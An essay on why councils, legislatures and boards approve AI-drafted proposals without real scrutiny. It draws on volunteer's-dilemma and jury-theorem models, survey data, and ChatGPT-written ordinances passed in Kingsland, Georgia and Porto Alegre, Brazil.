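# Why deliberative bodies approve AI outputs without scrutiny

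## What counts as review, and how to tell whether it happened

A deliberative body is a group that decides by discussing and voting, such as a city council, a parliament, a company board, a research ethics committee or a jury. Most of these groups write little of what they vote on. A proposer, which may be a person, an office or a system, submits a text, and the body approves, changes, postpones or refuses it. Usually it approves the text, often unanimously and without debate. AI systems now write some of these texts, and the vote may be the only chance for a person to stop a bad one. Whether the vote works as a check depends on whether anyone examined the text, which can be hard to find out.

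### From draft to vote

A city ordinance begins when a department or a council member wants something done and someone on the staff writes a draft. The city's lawyer checks it against state law, the finance office looks at the cost, and a committee of a few members may go through it and send it back. The clerk then puts it in the packet that members receive some days before the meeting where they vote. A small town may skip nearly all of these steps. Company boards and ethics committees have their own versions of them.

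The US House of Representatives follows the same route on a much larger scale. Nonpartisan lawyers in its Office of the Legislative Counsel turn members' ideas into bill text. The head of the office reported in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025) that it prepared 30,494 bills in the Congress of 2023–2024, while members introduced 10,564. At least 19,900 drafts were therefore never introduced. Burke also described the progress of one bill that was, the annual defense bill for 2025. The Armed Services Committee approved it by 57 votes to 1, at 1,008 pages. Members then filed more than 1,387 amendments and the House agreed to 338, by which time the bill had grown to 1,484 pages.

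### Real, nominal and upstream review

Real review is examination that could have found a fault in the proposal and changed the outcome. Suppose a town's draft parking ordinance sets a fine of $50. A council member compares it with the town's other fines, sees nothing odd, and votes yes along with everyone else. That was real review, even though it changed nothing, because she would have noticed a fine of $500 and her colleagues would have listened.

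Nominal review is approval by a body that has the power to refuse but did not examine the proposal. Suppose a typing error has turned the $50 into $500, and the council approves it 7–0 without anyone opening the file. The error goes unnoticed until a motorist reads the figure carefully.

In upstream review, staff, lawyers or a committee examine the draft before the deciding body votes. Here the city attorney spots the $500, corrects it, and sends the draft to a council that approves it without reading it.

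A council that relies on its attorney in this way does no more work than a council without one, but its residents are charged the correct fine. A nominal vote can therefore be a sensible division of labor, as long as the earlier check takes place and the members are right about what it covers.

Review seems to have worked in Everett, Washington. Sanford (2025), in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, used public records requests to get the chat logs of city staff. Some staff had used ChatGPT to update the city's comprehensive plan, the long document that guides its development. ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong percentages of residents in each racial group who were struggling with housing costs, and a staff member noticed and objected. The city council later approved updates containing large paragraphs of ChatGPT's output, and the published documents don't appear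 to contain factual errors. Mayor Cassie Franklin was unworried because so many people oversee the plan. She may well be right about this plan, but the evidence for that is in the chat logs, which became public because reporters requested them, and not in the council's vote.

Review that normally happens before a bill reaches members can also be skipped without leaving much trace in the document. Burke's office recently set up its first "formatting only" track, which lays out a client's existing text as a bill with no legal review, because not every client wants a full review and the lawyers are short of time. A member who later votes on such a bill sees the usual layout and could easily assume that lawyers had reviewed the text.

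### What a unanimous vote leaves open

The approval rate, the share of proposals that a body approves, is easy to compute but close to useless on its own. Suppose a city's staff write 100 proposals in a year, and 20 have a serious fault. Sponsors withdraw 10 of the faulty ones after hearing objections, and lawyers repair another 8, so 90 proposals reach the council, 2 of them faulty. A council that reads every page and refuses both approves 98%, while one that reads nothing approves 100%, and nobody could tell the two apart from a year of votes. If no proposals had been withdrawn or repaired, the careful council would have approved only 80%, with the same reading habits.

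The House figures suggest how large this filtering can be, though they don't show why any particular draft went no further. Some were surely weak, and others may have been duplicates or ideas whose sponsor lost interest.

A body may also approve most proposals because they are good, as a board with a competent chief executive should. Refusals don't prove that members read the proposals, since a council that splits along party lines can vote down half its agenda without reading it.

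### Better signs

Amendments are more informative than the tally, because they show that someone wanted different wording. A body can approve nearly everything and still change much of it first, as the modified applications at the US surveillance court suggest. An amendment that corrects the existing draft is a stronger sign of review than one that adds new material. The defense bill grew by 476 pages between committee and passage, so many of its 338 amendments presumably added material without changing the existing text.

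Questions and requests for information are stronger evidence of review when they concern a particular clause or number and the answer wasn't already in the papers. Postponing the vote until the proposer answers is stronger evidence still, because it delays the proposal over the missing information and shows that the outcome was open.

Meeting time mostly sets an upper limit on how much review the meeting could have included. If a board receives 200 pages on Friday and approves twelve items in fifteen minutes on Monday, any real examination happened over the weekend or before the board received the pages. A long meeting proves less, since members can spend an hour on the one item they all have opinions about.

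AI has started to make some of these signs less reliable. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) quotes a congressional aide who writes amendments to spending bills with Microsoft's Copilot. His subcommittee also used AI to suggest hearing witnesses and to help write lawmakers' questions for them. A staff member of Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time stamp, into the public summary of an amendment to the defense bill. A machine-written question can still expose a fault if someone listens to the answer and follows it up, but the number of questions is now weaker evidence of how much anyone read.

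The most direct measure of review is the share of existing faults that reviewers catch. A committee that catches 6 errors out of 60 is doing far worse than one that catches 3 out of 4, even though it will record more errors in its minutes. In ordinary business nobody knows how many faults are present, so researchers sometimes use a seeded fault, a deliberate error or fictitious proposal submitted to test whether reviewers notice. In McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested a similar test in which trained people and language models look for errors in the same draft legislation, and researchers compare what each finds.

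### What AI changes

Slow drafting used to limit how much a body had to read. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write federal safety regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft rule should take no more than 20 minutes, and that a rule should be ready for White House review within 30 days of the first idea. "We want good enough," Zerzan said, according to the meeting notes. One employee who saw a demonstration thought the staff's job would be to proofread.

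People have not started reading faster to match. At two minutes a page, the 1,484-page defense bill takes a person about 50 hours to read. Members can have AI read for them, and some do something close to that. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator, told McQue that she uses a language model to shorten long bills to a few sentences for colleagues whose support she wants. Colleagues who read only that summary have not reviewed the bill.

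Checking an AI draft can take longer than writing one. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* summarizes an August 2026 Politico investigation, in which a person who had advised the Office of the Legislative Counsel said its lawyers spend more time fixing AI-drafted bills than they would need to draft them from scratch. The errors are small but important, such as a tax credit where the sponsor needed a deduction, or a definition of "state" that leaves out Washington, DC.

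The size of the problem is unclear. Politico cited a 72% rise in requests to the office in the first 60 days of the current Congress, but over the first 13 months requests rose only 5.7%. If AI is straining the office, the main reason is probably that each draft takes more time, not that there are more drafts. Politico also found no case so far of the House or Senate voting on a bill written entirely by AI.

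A second change may matter more for the people who vote. A clean, complete draft used to be weak evidence that someone had thought about the subject, because it was hard to produce one otherwise. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how Ward Hussey, the main drafter of US tax law for much of the postwar period, worked. Members and staff first discussed the concept, then Hussey grilled the staff on their choices, the consequences and the alternatives before anyone wrote statutory language. Chatbots didn't end this practice, since the House tax committee gave up purely conceptual sessions in the mid-1990s, but they make it possible to go from an idea to something that looks like a statute without any such conversation.

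When officials approve an AI-drafted policy without making its choices themselves, they accept the draft's choices by default. The UNC School of Government's *Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* discusses a local AI policy that ChatGPT drafted. The draft already specified which uses to prohibit, which to allow and how risky each one was, and the School argues that officials who know the local context should make those judgments. A council member skimming such a draft would find no gaps that prompt questions about them.

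Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, is less alarmed. Calo told McQue that twenty-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and AI might improve on some of them, and that senior staff and then the members vet the drafts anyway. This is a fair reply where that vetting takes place, but its strength depends on how well the body concerned vets its drafts.

In research on people and machines, automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Overreliance is following AI advice when it is wrong.

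### How widely public bodies draft with AI

Surveys agree that use is common and has grown quickly:

- 88% of parliaments report using AI in some form, according to preliminary data in the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026). Use is often informal and undeclared.
- In the French National Assembly, half of the roughly 518 parliamentary assistants who answered an internal survey in early 2026 use AI at work every day, and another third at least weekly, report Bourgoin-Verdier, Bouligny and colleagues (2026), in *Une feuille de route pour intégrer l'IA au travail parlementaire*.
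- Among staff of US state legislatures, use rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025. *A State of the Art Welcome*, which gives the figures, adds a warning from the organization behind the survey that the true number is probably higher, since some people won't admit to it.
- Most of the 40 Ohio legislators who answered an anonymous poll in March 2026 use AI in their legislative work, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026).
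- More than four in five British councils in a Local Government Association survey use generative AI to create content and reports, up from seven in ten a year earlier, The MJ reported.
- 63% of 299 county employees in New York State use at least one generative AI tool, according to NYSAC's *New York County AI and GenAI Productivity Survey* (2026).

"Using AI" often means using it for email, and none of these surveys counts AI-written proposals. Some individual cases are known, including the ChatGPT-written ordinances that councils in Kingsland and Porto Alegre passed. *Artificial Intelligence in the Workforce* (Young, 2025) provides something closer to a rate. In its January 2025 survey of 2,000 US state and local employees, 46% used AI in their work, and 12% said their workplace had used it in developing policies, ordinances or programs. The survey is almost two years old, and 42% of the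 respondents worked in schools, so the share among people who write ordinances could be quite different.

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on parliamentary texts from before ChatGPT and on AI-written versions of them. They then ran it on recent British ministerial statements and on Swedish motions, which are formal proposals by members of parliament, and found a steady rise in undisclosed AI text in both countries from 2022 onward. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) used a cruder marker, the unspaced em-dash common in chatbot writing, and found that the share of US Congress members' press releases with at least one rose from about 13% to 24.8%. This marker can show a trend across many documents, but it can't identify the author of any single one. In most of the studies that Suvanto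 and colleagues cite, unaided readers recognized AI text only about as well as chance. Members who try to spot which agenda items need extra care because AI wrote them will therefore mostly fail.

The member also can't assume that someone checked the material before it arrived. In Young's survey, 42% of respondents said that staff review AI-generated content always or most of the time, and 28% said rarely or never. In *AI Is Already in the Local Government Workplace*, an interview for ICMA, the association of city and county managers, Young said it would be concerning if reports were going to the city council with AI results that the city manager or department head rarely or never checked.

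## Why each member may leave the reading to others

A council member who doubts that the city manager checked a report can read it herself, as can her eight colleagues. If any one of them finds a mistake, all nine benefit, but whoever reads the report gives up an evening, which is wasted if a colleague has already read it. Each member may reasonably hope that someone else will do it, so sometimes nobody reads the report.

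### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985) studied this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* as a game in which one volunteer can produce something that benefits everyone. Psychologists call the same tendency to leave action to others "diffusion of responsibility" when it occurs among bystanders at an emergency.

When the game is applied to a council of n members, one reader is enough to catch a fault. Every member gains B if at least one of them reads, but each member who reads loses c, which is smaller than B. So a member should read if nobody else will, and shouldn't if somebody else certainly will.

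Suppose that all members behave alike and none could gain by behaving differently, which game theorists call a symmetric equilibrium. Each member then has the same probability, q, of not reading.

1. A member who reads gets B − c for certain.
2. A member who doesn't read gets B only if at least one of the other n − 1 members reads. All of them skip the reading with probability q^(n−1), so this member expects B × (1 − q^(n−1)).
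3. The two amounts must be equal. If reading paid better, everyone would read, and then any one of them could safely stop. If skipping paid better, nobody would read, and then any one of them would gain by starting. Setting them equal gives q^(n−1) = c/B.
4. Therefore q = (c/B)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that all n members skip the reading is q^n = (c/B)^(n/(n−1)).

If reading costs a fifth of what each member gains from it, so that c/B = 0.2, the results are:

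| Members | Chance that a given member reads | Average number of readers | Chance that nobody reads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 4% |
| 9 | 18% | 1.6 | 16% |
| 36 | 4.5% | 1.6 | 19% |

The total amount of reading hardly changes with the size of the body, but the chance that nobody reads a given proposal rises, because 36 people who each read one proposal in 22 have no way of making sure that at least one of them reads it. Most of that rise has already happened at nine members, and the chance never exceeds 20%, however large the body.

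Diekmann also pointed out that the players do poorly. On average, each member gets B − c, the same as if she had read every proposal herself. The losses from faults that nobody catches cancel out all the time she saved.

In some versions of the game, large groups do better. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, assumed that people dislike not knowing the odds that someone else will step in. Under this assumption, the chance of getting a volunteer may still fall as small groups grow, but in larger groups it reaches 100%, because some people always volunteer and others never do. Experimenters have also observed this split, and it would fit a council where one member reads everything and the rest rely on her.

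### Better proposals, less reading

Reading a proposal is useful only if it has a fault, so B should depend on how many proposals are faulty. Suppose 10% of the proposals before the council of nine are faulty and c/B is still 0.2. Then 16% of proposals go unread, so about 1.6% of all proposals pass with a fault.

If the drafting improves so that only 5% of proposals are faulty, and B is proportional to that share, then B halves and c/B rises to 0.4. The chance that nobody reads rises to 0.4^(9/8), or about 36%. About 1.8% of all proposals are now faulty and pass, slightly more than before the drafting improved.

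At a fault share of 2%, the benefit a member gets from reading only equals the effort it takes, so nobody reads and the whole 2% passes. The town is better off than it was with the original, sloppier drafts only once the share drops below about 1.6%. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* (2009) describes the opposite case, in which greater damage from failure makes it more likely that somebody volunteers.

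This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real council. It assumes that one reading catches any fault, that reading takes everyone the same effort, that all members gain equally when a fault is caught, that they can't see who else has read, and that they know how many proposals are faulty. It also leaves out duty and fear of embarrassment, so members who feel either will read more than it predicts. The small rise from 1.6% to 1.8% is therefore unreliable, but it's plausible that better drafts improve what finally passes much less than one would expect.

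The assumption that members know what share of proposals contain faults may matter most when AI writes the proposals. Members decide whether to read based on how many faults they expect. If fluent drafts lead them to expect faults in 5% of proposals when the true share is still 10%, 36% of proposals go unread and about 3.6% of all proposals pass with a fault, more than twice as many as before.

### Naming a reader

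The game also has n lopsided equilibria. In each, one member reads and the others don't. Diekmann (1993) noted that groups usually can't reach these without coordination, because nothing in the game determines which member reads.

A chair can solve this problem by naming one reviewer. The reviewer knows that if she skips the reading, nobody will do it, so she would lose B to save c. In the example, someone now reads every proposal, and the average number of readings falls from 1.6 to one. Halving the share of faults no longer changes her behavior. She stops reading only when the share falls below 2%, and then she needs a reason other than her own gain to continue, such as pay or a rule.

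The weakness of designating one reviewer is that the other eight members stop reading. If any reader misses one fault in five, and different readers' misses are unrelated, a designated reviewer lets 20% of faulty proposals through. Nine uncoordinated members let through about 21%, because a second reader sometimes catches what the first one missed. The designated reviewer still saves time but loses nearly all of her advantage in accuracy. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whom the chair picks and how carefully that person reads.

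### Nine votes, one source

A deliberative body might hope that voting makes up for cursory reading. Nine people with fallible impressions could still reach the right decision by majority vote, and a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 supports this under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of each other, then the chance that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

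When nine people vote independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. That gain disappears if they all follow one source that is right 70% of the time, because the majority is then right only as often as the source.

Even when members vote by secret ballot and never speak to each other, their votes aren't independent in this sense, because they have all read the same staff report. If it misleads one of them, it will probably mislead the next. Dietrich and List (2004) showed in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that the majority can't be right more often than the evidence points the right way, however many jurors there are and however well they interpret it. If one report in ten would mislead even an ideal reader, a council can be right at most 90% of the time, whether it has nine members or nine hundred.

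If a staff report cites an invented court ruling that looks real, nine members can read the report closely and all be fooled, so someone has to look the ruling up. Discussion helps when members know different things, because it spreads information that only one of them had, but it adds little when they all have only the same packet.

Condorcet's conditions give a rough way to interpret a voting record. Nine independent voters who are each right 95% of the time would be unanimous in only 63% of votes. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated that with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, yet at least two advisers dissent about 61% of the time. So a council that votes 9–0 all year either faces very easy questions or has members who aren't judging independently.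 Sasahara and colleagues also point out that a unanimous panel looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

Members could each ask a chatbot about the proposal to get independent opinions, but those opinions would probably be less independent than they seem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to about two independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18). Its majority was right 72% of the time, against about 94% if the same models had erred independently. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in 9.1% of cases, while independence would predict about 0.02%. On the same three sets of questions, ten human annotators were equivalent to between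 4 and 5.8 independent judges.

Other tests found a similar loss, though its size varies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten AI judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), which is closer to the work of a council, reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

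Kohli's models are no longer the newest, but better ones may not help. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

### Who bears the cost of finding out

Condorcet took each voter's competence as given. Economists later asked what happens when voters have to work to become competent, and found a milder form of the volunteer's dilemma. Information is a public good because everyone gains from a better decision, no matter who did the research. *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004) models identical members, who therefore gather less information than would be best for the group.

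When members leave the reading to others, adding members can make decisions worse. Mukhopadhaya showed in 2003 that a larger jury may reach the correct verdict less often, because each juror has less reason to pay attention. This result assumes that all jurors behave alike. If they can agree on who will pay attention, extra jurors do no harm, which also supports assigning a specific member to do the reading.

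How much members prepare also depends on the voting rule. Persico found that requiring near-unanimity to change the status quo can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough. A member's preparation matters only when her vote could change the result. Under this rule, that requires nearly all the others to agree. They seldom do when their information is poor, so she has little reason to prepare.

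The economists agree more on the diagnosis than on the remedies. In *Appointed Learning for the Common Good*, Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada propose giving the decision to a small committee and paying its members in a way that rewards learning. In *Committee Design in the Presence of Communication*, Gerardi and Yariv (2004) also found that the best committees are limited in size, and that it can be better to use members' information less than fully if this gets them to collect it.

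*Optimal voting schemes with costly information acquisition* (2008) describes a procedure in which an organizer picks one member at a time, at random, to investigate and report. The organizer doesn't tell her how many others have gone before or what they found, so she can't copy a colleague or assume that the matter is already settled. The organizer stops when the evidence is strong enough, and the required strength falls with each report. No council is likely to run its meetings this way, but a clerk could privately ask one or two randomly chosen members to read a particular item.

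Disagreement can also lead members to read more. Zhao (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, showed that for a given voting rule a more polarized committee acquires more information. That seems right for an opposition member who reads the budget hoping to find something wrong with it. It also suggests that a friendly nine-member board would read less.

Attitudes to shirking may matter as much as any of these rules. In *Secret ballots and costly information gathering* (Guha, 2018), the same jurors can settle into either high or low attention if an inattentive juror is more likely to be wrong than right. They settle into high attention where people look down on shirking. A council where nobody minds if a member hasn't opened the packet could stay at low attention for years without any change in its rules.

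### Formal and real authority

In practice, a proposer chose the proposal, and members have an opinion about that proposer, which the discussion so far has left out. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. When a board approves whatever the chief executive brings, the board has formal authority and the chief executive has real authority.

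In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. If the superior finds out, she picks her own favorite, but otherwise she approves the subordinate's choice, because picking blindly could turn out much worse. Her approval is sensible given her ignorance, so what matters is how hard she tries to find out.

How much the superior gains by informing herself depends on e, the chance that the subordinate knows the options, and α, the fraction of the best possible result that she gets, on average, from the subordinate's favorite. Without informing herself she expects αe of the best result, so she can gain the remaining 1 − αe by informing herself. With a knowledgeable subordinate (e = 0.9) whose aims are close to hers (α = 0.9), the gain is 0.19. If α is only 0.5, it is 0.55, almost three times as much. People check a trusted proposer less, and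 in the model this is reasonable because they have less to gain from checking.

Aghion and Tirole used the same reasoning to explain what else leads to rubber-stamping:

- An overloaded superior has less time to learn about each decision.
- Urgency shortens the investigation, and if the superior trusts the subordinate enough she skips it altogether. A subordinate whose project she wouldn't like may therefore want to submit it late, although a late submission could itself make her suspicious.
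- Several superiors who share the gains each have less reason to investigate. This usually means less checking in total, but not if a little checking is nearly free. If a quick glance has a 10% chance of revealing what a member needs to know, nine glances have a 61% chance.

They also saw a benefit in a superior's restraint, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less work into finding good projects. In their model, a superior does best to take on more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise, because this convinces them that she will leave them alone.

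Much of this benefit disappears when an AI system writes the draft. The chance that the council will amend an ordinance probably doesn't make a language model research it less thoroughly. It might have that effect on the staff who write the prompts and check the output, so the argument still has some force for their work. Members also have more trouble judging how much to trust the draft. A council can learn over ten years how far a city manager's aims match its own, but the model behind the manager's drafts may change several times a year without anyone telling the members.

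### When it is efficient not to read

Members can have a good reason to leave a proposal unread. If one careful reading catches the fault, eight more waste time that members could spend on something else. A council that divides the reading would be better run than one where everyone reads everything.

Bognar, Börgers and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2014) went further in *An optimal voting procedure when voting is costly*, showing that in a highly simplified setting the best procedure counts abstention as a vote for a default decision. Members vote one after another until one side has a large enough majority, and the required majority shrinks over time. However, the model assumes that voters already know what they want and that their only burden is the act of voting. Silence is a reasonable sign that members accept a new color for the park benches, but it is weak evidence that a proposal has no faults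 when nobody has looked for them.

The earlier example can show the difference between dividing the work and leaving it undone. A member reading for her own benefit stops when fewer than 2% of proposals are faulty. The nine members together still gain from one reading as long as at least about 0.2% are faulty, because all nine benefit and only one has to read. Between those figures, it is worthwhile for someone to read, but no member wants to do it unprompted. For a public body, the lower figure should be lower still, since thousands of residents pay the $500 parking fine and the council members may not drive.

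Above that level, leaving the reading to others is efficient if the others do it. The Everett mayor's trust in the many people who oversee the city's plan is sound if one of them has the job of checking the percentages, but not if each is counting on the rest to do it.

The person who reads also needs aims close to the body's own and a source of information other than the proposer. A reviewer who checks a draft by asking the chatbot that wrote it may well get the same mistake back. A member who has no time to read can still withhold her vote until someone shows her evidence, such as the court ruling itself or the finance office's own figures, that rules out the worst outcomes. Aghion and Tirole mention such a case, in which an uninformed superior approves a project only after seeing proof that it isn't one of the harmful ones.

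Members also have less reason to read an output before approving it if the body can easily reverse its decision. Aghion and Tirole describe arrangements in which the subordinate goes ahead without approval and the superior steps in only if the results are bad enough to be worth stopping. A council loses little by waiting for the first complaint about a parking fine, because it can correct the fine at its next meeting, but it can't undo a demolition permit once the building is down.

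## Two councils that passed ordinances written by ChatGPT

In March 2026 the city council of Kingsland, Georgia, unanimously passed an ordinance that named a zoning district the city doesn't have. The members didn't know that ChatGPT had written most of the text. The council later rescinded the ordinance. In 2023 the council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, also voted unanimously for a law without knowing that ChatGPT had written all of it. Nobody has reported a serious fault in that law.

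### Kingsland's data center ordinance

Kingsland has about 20,000 residents, and Lee Spell has managed the city since 2014. Late in 2025 Spell heard talk of a possible data center, for which the city had no building standards. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), by the reporter Steven Hsieh, uses Spell's ChatGPT history to trace what happened next. Spell found regulations that DeKalb County, near Atlanta, had proposed but not adopted. On December 23 he told ChatGPT to rewrite them as a new ordinance for Kingsland, and it produced a draft in under a minute. ChatGPT wrote and edited most of the final document, including the preamble, the standards for water and noise, and the rules for testing generators.

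The mayor and council voted 3–0, with one member absent, to adopt it as Ordinance 2026-03 on March 9, 2026, 76 days after the prompt. According to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules*, the ordinance limited major data centers to industrial land, required a special permit for each, kept them 500 feet from residential zoning (300 in some cases) and required closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water. Just before the vote, a member said they didn't know who had put the ordinance together but called it "really good work."

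Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) describes some of what the members missed. The ordinance confined data centers over 100,000 square feet to light industrial and "heavy industrial" zones, but Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial district. The phrase probably came from DeKalb County. WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026) describes a later version of the county's draft that mentions light and heavy industrial districts and has the same 100,000-square-foot threshold. The error may have been harmless, since developers could still use light industrial land, but anyone who compared the ordinance with the city's list of districts would have found it in minutes.

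Another clause let the city manager, who had submitted the ordinance, waive the cooling requirement, which was one of the ordinance's protections for the water supply. That flexibility could be sensible, but a council might want to decide deliberately whether to allow it.

The most serious problem was that Kingsland passed the ordinance without the public hearing that Georgia law requires before a zoning decision. Spell maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary. ChatGPT couldn't hold the hearing, and the council could have read every word of the ordinance without noticing that nobody had.

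The ordinance began to unravel within weeks:

- **March 20:** Eleven days after the vote, a businessman named Kirk Tovey asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centers.
- **April:** Spell learned about the missing hearing at a meeting with Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper. Later that day, while working on a follow-up email to her, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law."
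- **April 24:** Lee (2026), in *The Tide*, reported Tovey's request, which was on the agenda that the city had posted early for its May 4 planning board meeting.
- **May 1:** The commander of the nearby Kings Bay submarine base asked the mayor to postpone the matter, citing the local water supply and power grid. The mayor replied that the city puts such requests "under close scrutiny," as The Current GA reported.
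- **May 4:** Tovey withdrew the request hours before the planning board was due to meet. The city had by then proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days, and Spell had apologized for an "unintentional procedural oversight."
- **May 5:** News4JAX's *‘We will be back’* (2026) reported a rally by residents. On the same day the surrounding county adopted a six-month moratorium on data centers, according to The Current GA, which also reported that Spell was recommending one for the city.
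- **May 11:** The council was due to vote on the suspension, which would also stop staff from processing data center applications.
- **By December 2:** The council had rescinded the ordinance, according to Downing (2026), in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*.

Local governments make the same procedural mistake without any reported help from AI. Commissioners in Jones County, Georgia, passed data center rules in September 2025 and rescinded them seven weeks later. GPB's *Jones County rescinds zoning ordinances around data centers due legal issues* (2025) explains that the county advertised the hearing too late, because notice had to appear in a local newspaper 15 to 45 days ahead. Commissioner Sam Kitchens said that data center developers could have sued to invalidate the rules. Kingsland faced the same risk. If a court had thrown out its ordinance, the city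 would again have had no standards, with a request for nearly 700 acres pending.

In DeKalb, where the text came from, commissioners discussed the regulations for about a year and kept a moratorium in place meanwhile. By June 2026 a new draft had widened the buffer around homes from 500 feet to 750. On June 23 the commissioners voted 5–2 to defer the matter until August, then reconsidered and rejected the regulations unanimously. The successive drafts and the split vote are signs that people were examining the regulations, though the rejection doesn't prove that they were bad. Kingsland, by contrast, adopted its version in eleven weeks without waiting to see what DeKalb would change.

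### The rest of Spell's chat history

Spell gave Hsieh an export of 1,974 ChatGPT sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. After going through them, Hsieh concluded that an ordinance picked at random from the last couple of years probably contains some language from ChatGPT and may consist mostly of it. This conclusion is the reporter's judgment and isn't based on a count.

*ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (AI Governance Institute, 2026) mentions ChatGPT sessions as short as three minutes before the text went onto the council's agenda. ChatGPT produced a policy on the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act in about 15 seconds. It wrote another policy, on discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, from a single prompt. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes that prompt, which was little more than a request for a Title VI policy for the City of Kingsland.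 The council passed the policy four days later with only the contact details changed.

An ordinance on backflow, which is water flowing the wrong way into the public supply, is more revealing because ChatGPT also suggested what to write next. It offered to turn a draft into a full ordinance, add a resolution setting fees and write a guide for staff, and Spell answered "yes" each time. Two weeks later the city approved the package almost unchanged.

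The package included a $25 annual registration fee, which the city's water superintendent told Hsieh should have been a one-time charge. The superintendent also didn't recognize another of the fees, according to Downing. So the city already employed someone who could spot the mistake. Apparently, either nobody asked the superintendent about the fee before the vote, or the answer didn't reach the draft.

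Spell told Hsieh that a person reviews every ordinance, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written if it meets the city's needs without editing. That is reasonable in principle, because a careful reader may find nothing to change. The chat history doesn't disprove his account, since it records what Spell typed and not what he or his staff read afterward. After the three-minute sessions, the city still had four days to read the Title VI policy and eleven weeks to read the data center ordinance, though AI Governance Institute treats the sessions' length as evidence that oversight failed.

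The faults in the ordinances are better evidence against him. Whoever reviewed the data center ordinance didn't compare its zones with the city's code, or did so carelessly, and the water fees weren't settled with the person who runs the water system. Someone may well have reviewed the ordinances, but not thoroughly enough to catch these errors.

One reason is probably that Kingsland has few people to do it. Spell often does work that would otherwise go to an in-house lawyer, a grant writer or a communications officer, and he told Hsieh that ChatGPT gives him time to visit construction projects. In a larger city, a lawyer usually checks drafts that someone else requested. When one official does both jobs, the council has less prior review to rely on, whether or not AI is involved.

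The council also had good reason to trust Spell. In October 2025, two months before the data center prompt, the City of Kingsland honored him with a proclamation for 40 years of public service, 30 of them with the city. He must have looked like the trusted subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model, whom a superior has little to gain by checking. But the members had learned to trust Spell's work over decades, and now they were applying that trust to drafts from a chatbot. Nobody told them about the change before they voted, and Kingsland had no documented policy on using AI.

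### Porto Alegre's water meter law

When thieves in Porto Alegre stole a water meter from someone's front yard, the city's water authority charged the resident for a new one. In June 2023 Ramiro Rosário, one of the city's 36 councilors, used a 49-word prompt to ask ChatGPT for a bill to stop the charges. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT produced eight articles and a rationale, but the text broke off because of its length limit. Rosário didn't notice until the council's Legislative Drafting Section warned him, and he went back to ChatGPT to fix it.

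Jeantet and Savarese report in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* that Rosário made no changes of his own to the bill. The bill went through several committees, the council approved it unanimously, and the mayor signed it in late November. The following week, Rosário revealed that ChatGPT had written it.

The secrecy was deliberate. Rosário wanted to start a debate about AI and to show how much Brazil could save on public employees, whose salaries and pensions cost more than 13% of its gross domestic product. In a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished, he said that his colleagues "would never have signed it if they'd known." He had also picked a dull subject so that the bill would pass easily. (Many councils put such items on a consent agenda and pass them together without debate.)

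ChatGPT added one clause that Rosário had never thought of, which exempted owners from paying the water bill if the authority failed to replace a stolen meter within 30 days. He didn't know where the 30 days came from, but he liked the clause and quickly decided to keep it.

The water authority was the body to ask whether 30 days is a realistic deadline, but it never replied when Rosário asked for help with the bill. Normally his six-person team would have spent several days on such a bill, discussing the wording, finding out how the authority works and checking the bill against Brazil's very long constitution. ChatGPT took 15 seconds. Rosário described the usual process mainly as a waste of time, with a lot of coffee breaks, and some of it surely was. But someone finding out how the authority works would also ask how long it needs to replace a meter.

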